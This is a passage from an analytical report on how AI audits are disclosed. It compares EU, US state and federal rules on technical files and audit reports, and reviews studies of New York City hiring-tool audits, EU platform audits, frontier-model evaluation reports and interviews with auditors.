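The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring all four documents, though mostly for regulators rather than the public. It classes most hiring tools as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider, usually its developer, must compile a technical file. Annex IV of the Act requires the file to include datasheets on where the training data came from and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned, along with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The file must also describe how the provider manages risks and any relevant changes made over the system's lifetime.

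The provider keeps this file for ten years and shows it to national authorities on request. The public can see an entry in an EU database that gives the system's purpose, its status and, for most systems, its instructions for use. Those instructions must state how accurate the system is and, "when appropriate", how it performs for particular groups of people. That qualifier gives a provider whose system performs poorly for women an incentive to leave the result out.

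Under the Act, the provider of a hiring tool assesses the system itself, with no need for an outside auditor, and signs a declaration that it conforms. The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not planned for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The definition leaves unclear whether a repair like version 2.4 of the invented hiring tool counts, and the provider makes the first judgement. The provider can also avoid a reassessment by describing likely changes in the original file, since planned changes do not count.

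These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. On that timetable, vendors of hiring tools do not yet have to compile the file.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model and give this to the AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data. The official template calls for large companies to name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. Meta's one-line description of the LLaMA 2 data would not meet the template's requirements. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027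 to comply, so some older models still lack a summary.

Developers of the largest models have extra duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in final form in July 2025. Signatories have to send the AI Office a Model Report on each of these models by the time they release it, or shortly afterwards in some circumstances. The report describes the risk assessment, test results and safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It includes any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification if none took part.

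Under the Code, a Model Report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If the developer has reason to think the justification has been seriously undermined, it must update the report and add a log of what it changed and why. For the most capable models, it must generally do so at least every six months. Audit cards and the proposal by Brundage and colleagues have similar provisions, but the developer writes the Model Report itself and nobody outside has to attest to it.

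Little of this has to reach the public. Signatories have to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. A developer could plausibly argue that its summary needs only a few pages. The full reports should still help the AI Office, which can ask follow-up questions.

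### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on companies' published statements. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting frontier developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. There is little verification so far, because the law does not require an audit.

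Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and states how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators only has to say so. The law does not require developers to describe their training data, and the justification they publish covers changes to the framework, not changes to the model.

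Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. California therefore gives the public an explanation that the EU gives only to regulators. But platforms in the EU must send regulators the complete report straight away, while a California official who suspects an improper redaction would have to ask the developer for the original.

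The two approaches would work better together. If a developer blacked out a paragraph, labeled it "details of an unrepaired vulnerability" and sent the full text to a regulator, readers would know what kind of information was missing and that the regulator could check the reason for the redaction.

New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's, and Illinois has added an annual audit. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the new Illinois law, SB 315, requires the audits of frontier developers to be independent and sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. The Coalition is an advocacy group that contributed to the bill's wording and is enthusiastic about the law.

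Two other states, California and Virginia, have started with the auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition, California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia has enacted HB 797, which only orders a study of how the state could license independent verification organisations. None of the three measures requires AI developers to publish anything. A register could still help readers of a favourable report find out who the auditor is, which they often cannot do now.

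### The FRONTIER Act

A federal audit requirement exists only as a bill, H.R. 9925. Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other House members introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. OpenAI has endorsed parts of H.R. 9925, which CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes as the first time the company has supported a federal mandate for outside assessments.

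The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place more duties on larger developers. Every developer of a frontier model, defined as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, would have to publish a transparency report with each new model. A developer would count as "large" if it had also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. This definition would include a start-up with rich investors and few customers, which California's revenue test could miss. The bill would let officials raise these thresholds but not lower them. This seems a mistake, because more efficient training methods could let dangerous models fall below them.

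According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would publish a safety framework and hire a third party each year to audit whether they had followed it. Apart from the audit fee, neither could have a financial interest in the other. A redacted audit report would go to the public, the US Attorney General, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and any state attorneys general who opted in. A vague framework would be easy to follow, so a lot would depend on the minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would have to issue within 180 days.

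The very largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same three years, would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are acceptable. The verifier could see unredacted material at any time. The bill defines acceptable safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But there is no established method for weighing faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

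The licensing rules would give verifiers a strong reason to put recommendations in writing. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer had ignored it. Applicants for a licence would also have to explain how they would check that developers carry out corrective action. Together, the rules would create a mitigation plan and some record of follow-up, which most proposals for frontier audits lack. The rules might also encourage verifiers to recommend everything they can think of, in case something goes wrong later.

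The public might see little of that record. The sponsors' summary mentions publishing the annual compliance audit but not the verifiers' assessments. According to the summary, developers may redact transparency reports to protect trade secrets, security and "risk-prevention mechanisms". If they could also redact audit reports to protect risk-prevention mechanisms, they could withhold most of a mitigation plan, although the bill does contemplate standards for how developers justify their redactions.

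The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier transparency, auditing or incident reporting. According to the summary, this clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. If Congress passed the bill, a federal audit might replace the Illinois one instead of adding to it.

The table compares the main regimes. A dash means that the law has no such requirement.

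| Law and status in December 2026 | Description of the data | Test results | Mitigation plan | Change record | What the public sees | What may be removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, in force | Justification of samples | Annex with any tests the auditor ran | Implementation report within a month | – (next audit looks back) | Audit and implementation reports | Confidential, security-related or harmful details |
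| Local Law 144, in force | Source, explanation and number unknown | Counts, rates and impact ratios | – | – | The whole summary | Ratios for very small groups |
| AI Act, high-risk systems, postponed | Datasheets | Signed test reports | Description of risk management | Changes over the system's lifetime | Database entry and instructions | The technical file stays private |
| AI Act, general-purpose models, in force; Code voluntary | Summary of training data | Model Report | Safeguards in the Model Report | Updates with a log | Training data summary; sometimes a short Model Report | Commercial secrets and details of safeguards |
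| SB 53, in force | – | Summaries of risk assessments | General framework | Reasons for changing the framework | Framework and transparency reports | Trade secrets and security-related details, with an explanation |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | – | Risk assessments | Framework; verifiers' corrective actions | Verifiers check corrective action | Framework, transparency reports and redacted audit report | Trade secrets, security-related details and risk-prevention mechanisms |

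### Guidance in 21 governance frameworks

Most governments have not specified what an evaluation report should contain. *Audit Cards* scored 21 governance frameworks on whether they required or recommended reporting each part of its template. The sample contains six government frameworks, six AI company policies, and nine other documents, such as summit declarations and NIST's risk management guidance.

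Of the 21 frameworks, 16 covered review of the work, 15 covered what the evaluators tested, 13 covered the methods and 11 covered the evaluators' identity. Only eight covered the integrity of the process, including who chose and paid the evaluators, and just two covered access and resources. The company policies did better than most of the government frameworks. All six covered what was tested, the methods and review of the work, while Brazil's bill and South Korea's law scored zero in every category.

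These scores are generous because a framework got the same credit for recommending a disclosure as for requiring it. Some are also out of date. The EU's perfect score depends partly on the third draft of the Code of Practice, the US entry is an executive order that has since been repealed, and the survey came too early to include SB 53 or the Illinois law. Still, the difficulty of the subject doesn't seem to explain the omissions. The DSA makes auditors attach their contracts and declare their interests, but five of the six government frameworks in the survey neither required nor recommended anything similar.

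## What published audit reports contain when researchers count and score them

New York City's hiring law and the EU's platform rules have produced enough public audit reports for researchers to study them as a group. Frontier developers and outside evaluators have also published reports, mostly without being legally required to. Some researchers have only counted the reports, while others have checked what is missing from them or scored them item by item.

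### Counting hiring audits

In autumn 2023, about four months after enforcement of Local Law 144 began, 155 Cornell University students looked for the audit summaries that employers must post. They searched as a keen job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit report, 13 had posted the notice telling applicants that a tool will assess them, and 11 had posted both.

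That rate, about 5%, may be too high for employers in general. The researchers drew their sample from a pool of 511 employers, most of which hire Cornell graduates or offer popular internships. The pool also included employers whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot search, which turned up 14. Ten or eleven of those would be expected to be in the sample, so they could account for more than half of the 18 reports.

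The count does not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges this for itself, so two companies using the same software can have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

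Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may send the notice by email after someone applies. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have posted the report somewhere obscure, or have an audit that it prefers not to publish. Some of these reasons are lawful and some are not, and an outsider cannot tell which one applies.

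Some employers posted their audit reports where they were hard to find, which was clearly part of the problem. Students who found no audit report clicked through 19 pages on average, and only 31% of the documents students flagged as possible audit reports were actually audit reports. One employer posted its audit below a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

Deliberate withholding is harder to establish, but employers have a motive. Under the researchers' reading of the law, the city could fine an employer at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. A published audit with a low impact ratio would give plaintiffs evidence. One employer took its report down before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.80 in two demographic categories. The employer may have removed the report only because it stopped using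 the tool in New York, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

The sample's 18 reports included duplicates, leaving 13 distinct ones. The results in these looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. Employers would produce this pattern if they mostly hid bad results, but fair tools or mismeasurement would produce it too, and the published reports alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

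### What the hiring audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for reports for *Auditing the Audits* and assembled a much larger collection. They found 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024, which cover 116 audits. They count the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team has released its data and code for anyone to check.

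In this collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding of nine low ratios out of 386. The 13 reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each, so the nine low ratios could have been spread over most of the reports or confined to one. A newspaper could truthfully write either that almost all published ratios pass the four-fifths rule or that most audits contain a failure. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

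The reported ratios are often based on incomplete data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for more than half of them. To test how much this could matter, the researchers assumed, for each group in turn, that every unidentified applicant belonged to it and that the tool had selected either all of them or none. Under these assumptions, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.80.

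This is a deliberately extreme case, since the same unidentified applicants cannot belong to every group at once. When the researchers instead divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could still fall below 0.80. To narrow the range, Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing selection rates for the unidentified applicants too.

Sixteen percent of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In others, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. An auditor can complete the city's form with such data without providing any evidence about how the tool treats real applicants. For another 9% of reports, the researchers could not tell what kind of data the auditor had used.

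Even simple figures such as impact ratios were hard to compare across tools, because auditors calculated them in different ways. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of audits reported at least one ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had chosen a comparison group other than the most selected one. Some tables also listed selection rates that did not match the counts printed next to them.

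Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by HireVue also appear to include figures from the same analyses. Pooling data is legal, but readers often cannot tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. A job applicant would presumably care most about that employer.

The law requires employers to disclose when they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find this date in 86% of the audits. A missing date is stronger evidence of a breach than a missing report, because an employer that posts an audit has usually accepted that the law applies. However, some of the audits came from software vendors, which the law doesn't bind.

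Employers also made it hard to track a tool from year to year. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but only 13 counterparts from 2024. Employers don't need to audit a tool again once they stop using it, which may explain some of the gaps. In other cases, an employer or auditor had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so anyone who hadn't saved a copy lost access to the earlier results. The researchers had to drop one report because it disappeared before they could verify their data from it.

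Auditors and vendors described these reports with more confidence than the contents justified. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed. Because employers can withhold failed audits, outsiders can't tell whether the firm is lenient or its clients left the failures unpublished.

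### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential breaches. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results.

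The gap between one and 17 arose because the agency neither used its own workbook for such checks nor sought the help available from the city's technology office. The 17 are potential breaches that nobody has ruled on, and several may belong to the same company, so they do not show that half of the companies broke the law.

The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits. The agency therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply, and missed any that had published nothing. The Comptroller's review and the Cornell study together show that you can't tell whether an employer complied with the law just from whether it published an audit.

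To find the other employers, the agency relied mainly on complaints, but it rarely received any. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's public hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer suspected of breaking the law. The agency responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence, because the agency had not looked for violations itself and most of the test calls had not reached it.

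The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of posted audits and monitoring of the annual deadline. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to search proactively for breaches, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt describe these refusals plainly, even though their employer, DCI Consulting, has a stake in the subject. DCI produced a fifth of the audit reports in the collection studied by Gerchick and colleagues, including those with the duplicated HireVue results.

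The agency may be less passive now. It has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities. The law firm defends companies in such investigations, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but it does advise clients to inventory their automated hiring tools.

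### Audit reports on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has no equivalent of null compliance, because the European Commission names the platforms that must be audited. Nineteen providers published their first reports at the end of 2024. Researchers instead find it hard to interpret the audit opinions in these reports.

*From regulation to reality*, an article in Compact by authors from the accountancy firm KPMG, counts 18 of the 19 overall opinions as negative. One failed obligation is enough for a negative overall opinion, so the count is less damning than it looks. It also combines two kinds of opinion that accountants distinguish. A qualified opinion means that the company complied except in certain respects, while an adverse opinion means that it did not comply.

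KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second round of reports, which covered 21 platforms and two search engines. Duties related to content moderation drew more negative opinions than any others that year. This does not necessarily mean that platforms behave worst at moderation. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a platform gave a user reasons for removing a post, but showing that a platform failed to reduce a broad risk to public debate is much harder. Auditors may therefore record fewer failures to reduce such risks, even if those failures are more serious.

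Academic work on these reports has only just begun. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examines the audits of 19 platforms and search engines as a possible remedy for outsiders' long-standing doubts about the accuracy and completeness of the data platforms publish about themselves. Solarova and Pecher (2026) compare how selected reports treat three duties that involve algorithms: the limits on profiling minors, the transparency of recommender systems, and the limits on using sensitive data to target advertisements. *DSA Audits*, from the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, compares how selected reports treat the duty to let influencers label their paid posts.

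Comparing one duty at a time is sensible because it holds the legal requirement constant, but the standard still varies because auditors start from benchmarks that each platform sets for itself. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticizes the first round overall but counts the publication of these benchmarks among the useful disclosures. Readers can use them to see when two platforms have both received a positive conclusion for meeting quite different targets.

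Each platform hires one audit firm, so it is hard to tell whether a harsh report reflects the platform's behaviour or the auditor's strictness. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers and gave unfavourable findings on some duties that the European Commission was already investigating. X hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) presents the switch as a substitute for carrying out FTI's recommendations.

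X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, but its two reports are difficult to compare because both the auditor and the year changed. A milder report from BDO could mean that X had improved or that BDO applies a lower standard. The cleanest test would be for two firms to audit the same duty on the same platform in the same year, which would be expensive for all 23 services but feasible for a few.

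European officials have been less critical of the first round than outsiders have. One told MLex that the auditors had worked "diligently", the exercise was largely a success, and many companies were already correcting themselves. The official also said the Commission was watching the audit market for problematic dynamics. Both sides may be right, since an auditor can follow the prescribed procedure carefully and still use a benchmark that is too easy.

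### Scoring frontier reports

*Audit Cards* contains the most systematic study of reports on frontier models. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports, dated from October 2023 to February 2025, against the three principles and six headings of their template. A report got 2 points for covering an item comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out. The average across all nine items was 0.86.

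The table gives the average score for each of the six headings and the number of reports that got each score, which makes the averages easier to interpret. The counts come from the published scores.

| Heading | Comprehensive (2) | Minimal (1) | Nothing (0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was tested | 5 | 15 | 0 | 1.25 |
| How | 3 | 17 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Review | 4 | 14 | 2 | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0.75 |
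| Access and resources | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0.35 |
| Integrity of the process | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0.15 |

Every report therefore described its tests at least briefly, but none gave a full account of what the evaluators could see, how long they had, who chose them or who paid. Even the three reports that scored a point for integrity mostly described contracts with the people who took the same tests as the model for comparison, and included little about the evaluators themselves.

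Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and government AI safety institutes). They averaged slightly higher overall, at about 0.97 compared with 0.80 for the developers' own reports, but all seven scored zero for integrity. This gap matters more for outside evaluators than for developers, whose conflict of interest in testing their own models is obvious even when undisclosed. Readers turn to outside evaluators mainly for their independence, so they need to know the terms on which the evaluators worked.

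Scores also varied within a single company. Google DeepMind's four documents scored 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44. The type of document may partly explain this variation. Meta's research paper on Llama 3 scored 1.11 and its shorter model card 0.78, although both describe the same family of models. Someone who reads only the card misses information that Meta published in the paper, so a low score for one document doesn't prove that the company kept the information secret.

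Mistral's report and the one on DeepSeek's R1 model scored lowest, at 0.22. Both gave only a minimal account of what was tested and how.

The study is limited by its three-point scale, which scores one sentence about limitations much like a page of them, and by its 20 chosen reports, which are not a random sample. The template was also written after the reports, so Staufer and colleagues scored them on questions the evaluators had not been asked to answer. Reporting has changed since February 2025. For example, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic disclosed one evaluator's job talks with the company, a kind of detail missing from all seven outside reports in the sample.

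Brundage and colleagues' review of current practice gives a similar picture of outside assessment as of January 2026. Most assessors work from public information and publicly available products. Those who get deeper access usually sign individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues rate the best existing work at AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Their account fits the 20 scored reports, which disclose almost no contract terms.

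A broader scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, rates what companies disclose about their leading models, including training data, computing power and use after release. In the 2025 edition, the average company scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, partly because the researchers had added companies and changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score suggests that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, although IBM has less to lose from disclosure than the developers of the most capable models.

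### Good reports and good audits

All of these scores measure what the reports disclose. Staufer and colleagues did not judge how well anyone had carried out an evaluation, and a report could get full marks for review by stating that there had been no outside review and explaining why. A poor audit can therefore score highly if the auditor describes it fully.

A thorough audit can produce a sparse public report. New York requires employers to publish only a summary, so a single page of figures may come from a careful audit that also produced a long confidential report. An evaluator of frontier AI models may spend months inside a company but be allowed to publish only three paragraphs. Ranking auditors by their public reports would favour those whose clients allow more disclosure, and it could penalise an auditor who accepted strict confidentiality in exchange for better access.

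Someone would have to see the confidential work to tell these cases apart. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the US body that oversees financial auditors. Until the non-profit exists, they want companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for independent studies, with public results, of how many audits take place and how good they are. Those studies would need access to the auditors' working papers, or they would have the same limits as existing counts and scores.

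## What auditors and audited companies say in interviews and surveys

Published reports show what auditors left out, but rarely why. An auditor who omits the number of applicants with no recorded race may never have had the number, may have promised to keep it secret, or may have thought that nobody would read it. Four studies asked practitioners what hinders disclosure.

The earliest of the four studies is the *Who Audits the Auditors?* survey. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with auditors about the software, checklists and other tools they use. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with people working under New York City's hiring law. The fourth study is the set of expert interviews in *Audit Cards*.

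| Study | Date | Who took part | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Survey in September and October 2021 | 152 survey respondents, 56 of whom had worked on an audit; 10 interviews | 57 respondents from a list of 438 people in the field; 95 through social media and a newsletter |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Published in 2024 | 35 people at 24 organisations | The researchers' own networks, then referrals |
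| Groves and colleagues | July 2023 to January 2024 | 17 people | 42 invitations to auditors with published reports, contacts and referrals |
| *Audit Cards* | Published in 2025 | 10 people, 2 of them left out of the analysis | Chosen for their expertise |

Few of these people represent audited companies. The New York study includes two people with experience at hiring or employment platforms but nobody from an employer that had to publish an audit. *Audit Cards* lists one person at a frontier developer. Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed two executives of Pymetrics, the hiring platform, and three internal audit leads at technology companies. Most of the evidence about why companies resist disclosure therefore comes from auditors talking about their clients.

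The studies also overlap. Inioluwa Deborah Raji co-wrote the 2021 survey and the study of audit tools, and Briana Vecchione co-wrote the study of audit tools and the New York interview study. Because the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, some people may have taken part in more than one study. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) also reports that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections, but it cites the earlier studies and adds no new testimony on this point.

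### Clients and vendors hold the data

All four studies found that auditors depend on others for access. In the 2021 survey, 58% of auditors working as contractors and 50% of those with no contract lacked access they needed to data or technical parts of the system, while no internal auditors did. Only 16 respondents had worked as contractors and 11 without a contract, so one different answer would change either figure by at least six percentage points.

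New York's law makes it harder for auditors to get data because it places duties on the employer, while the software vendor often has the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the vendor was the only adversary in the process and that the auditor had to be quite aggressive to get the data. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept them from getting data they needed.

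Another auditor said that some clients shared little data at first and gave full access only after the early results showed a problem. An auditor whose first results looked good might therefore never see the rest. The city's guidance also includes very little on how to sample the data. One auditor said it would be easy to pick rows "that would give stellar results", but insisted that the firm would not do so.

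Auditors may need documentation as well as data. They told Ojewale and colleagues that companies often left out how they had sampled the data, where it came from, which model version it described and why they had made particular design choices. A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and which ones could sensibly be combined. A good datasheet would save much of that time, so data descriptions are useful to auditors as well as to readers of their reports.

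An auditor at a campaigning non-profit complained that companies usually let in only people willing to say nice things about the technology. A journalist in the same study thought that inside access "can actually be a trap" and preferred to test a system's outputs from outside. Outside auditors see less, but no client can stop them from publishing. In the 2021 survey, half of the auditors with no contract said they always disclosed their results.

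Two people interviewed for *Audit Cards* pointed out that frontier developers grant outside access voluntarily. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that developers still control the terms and that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed in September 2026. All four interview studies predate that arrangement.

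### Missing data on protected groups

Groves and colleagues provide most of the evidence on this obstacle. Some employers did not collect data on sex or ethnicity because they considered it sensitive, then claimed that their tools could not be biased without it. One client had no data on sex and assumed a 50/50 split because the US population is divided roughly that way. If an auditor assumed that women made up half the applicants and half the people selected, the impact ratio would be 1.00 whatever the tool had done.

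Interviewees also said that auditors still often guess people's race or sex from their names, although the city forbids it. This testimony is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the interviewees' own profession, but it does not show how common the practice is.

The 2021 survey also found that auditors leave some groups out even when they could test for them. Age, race and sex were the only protected categories that more than half of the auditors considered. Alex Vaughan, the chief scientist at Pymetrics, said that very small groups give samples too small to analyse. The company's chief executive, Frida Polli, worried that correcting a tool for combinations of race and sex could itself break the law, because it would be treating people differently on those grounds.

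Only the New York interviews describe missing records in any detail, but Gerchick and colleagues found gaps in most published audits, which supports the interviewees' accounts.

### Confidentiality and fear of liability

Several auditors told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that agreements with clients prevented them from sharing their work. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, said clients would not hire an auditor who demanded disclosure. Of 43 auditors, 16 said they needed to be able to publish a report but could not. In the New York interviews, confidentiality agreements came up mainly as an obstacle to getting data, so the direct evidence that they prevent publication comes from the 2021 study.

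The same number of auditors, 16 of 43, said they could not create even an internal report. The survey results do not include a reason, but the interviews suggest one. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, said many legal teams believe a company is safer if it does not know how much its models discriminate. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute said that lawyers block internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability". A company that reasons this way objects to any written findings, so a promise to redact the public version would not reassure it.

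Groves and colleagues found similar concerns in New York. One interviewee said that a published audit could become the basis for a lawsuit, and the researchers list the social consequences of an unfavourable report among the pressures on employers. These concerns may explain why few audits have been published, but no employer in the study confirmed this.

Auditors also face legal risks. In the 2021 survey and in the study by Ojewale and colleagues, journalists and other outsiders said they feared prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they collected data in ways that broke a platform's terms of service. Platforms can also retaliate without going to court. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were using volunteers' data to audit its advertising. These risks mostly discourage people from starting an audit, so tiered disclosure of the results would do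 little to help.

Confidentiality makes these obstacles harder to study. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which analyses public audit reports on large platforms in the EU, notes that interviews with the auditors may be infeasible because of their non-disclosure agreements. If the auditors with the strictest contracts refuse interviews, interview and survey studies will underestimate how much those contracts prevent auditors from disclosing.

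### No agreed format

All four studies report a lack of shared standards, though not all in the same sense. In 2021, only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. An internal audit lead at a social media company said there were "literally no standards".

Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools, more than 180 of which help people set or manage standards. Auditors found many of these too vague, or too focused on fairness at the expense of privacy and other concerns. Only two of the 390 help auditors communicate their results, and both only visualise datasets. The researchers found no registry of audit reports.

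New York prescribes a table of results, but according to Groves and colleagues, the public reports still range from the bare ratios to long assessments of how a company governs its AI. Their interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some thought that auditors should help clients fix problems, while others thought that giving advice would compromise an auditor's independence. Readers of two New York reports could easily assume that the auditors had done the same job, even if one had spent months advising the client.

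*Audit Cards* analysed interviews with eight people, four of whom wanted clearer guidance on how long evaluations of frontier models should take. One said it was hard to keep track of time and other resources in a chaotic situation. Evaluators would have to report this information on the audit card, so they would need to start recording their hours before they begin writing.

### The cost of writing up

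There is little evidence that reports take too long to write. The interviewee at a frontier developer said reports omit how evaluators were selected and trained because of a lack of time and a belief that the technical details are enough to show quality. Staufer and colleagues also warn that completing an audit card could burden small organisations, but this is their expectation about a template they had just designed.

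Other studies found that cost matters but did not separate the cost of writing the report from that of the rest of the audit. Auditors in the 2021 survey ranked cost and companies' reluctance to be audited as their two biggest barriers. In New York, clients asked whether the audit was a good use of resources. None of the four studies measured how many hours a report takes to write. Measuring this would be easy and would show whether a shorter template is worth the lost detail.

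Writing things down can also help the client. One New York auditor said the audits had given companies a single document about their AI system. Another interviewee said staff across a company realized they could have a say in how the company develops and uses AI.

### Support for disclosure and actual disclosure

In the 2021 survey, 82% of respondents said the law should require disclosure of audit results. When researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven linked to any documentation and four to results. These counts are not directly comparable with the 82%.

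The 82% support for compulsory disclosure appears to cover all 152 respondents, although the paper sometimes attributes it to auditors. Most respondents had never worked on an audit, so they could support it without risking a client. Sixty-five described themselves as advocates, and many had volunteered after seeing a public invitation, which probably attracted people who already cared about the issue. Of all respondents, 42% wanted the full code, method and outcomes disclosed, and 39% wanted only the key metrics.

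The number of links to reports probably understates how many auditors publish. The survey was anonymous, and linking to a report would have identified the auditor. Some may also have skipped the question because it took effort. The 16 auditors who said they needed to publish but could not are better evidence of an obstacle to publishing, because they described their own experience.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also argue that publishing audits does not seem to reduce trust in auditors. When they asked survey respondents to name the best auditors in the field, every auditor named by several people had published at least one audit. However, respondents were unlikely to name auditors whose work they had never seen. The names also included Raji and Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote the study, and the researchers had advertised the survey in the newsletter of the Algorithmic Justice League, which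 Buolamwini founded. The result shows that publishing can make an auditor well known among people who follow the subject, but it is little evidence of whether paying clients would mind having their audits published.

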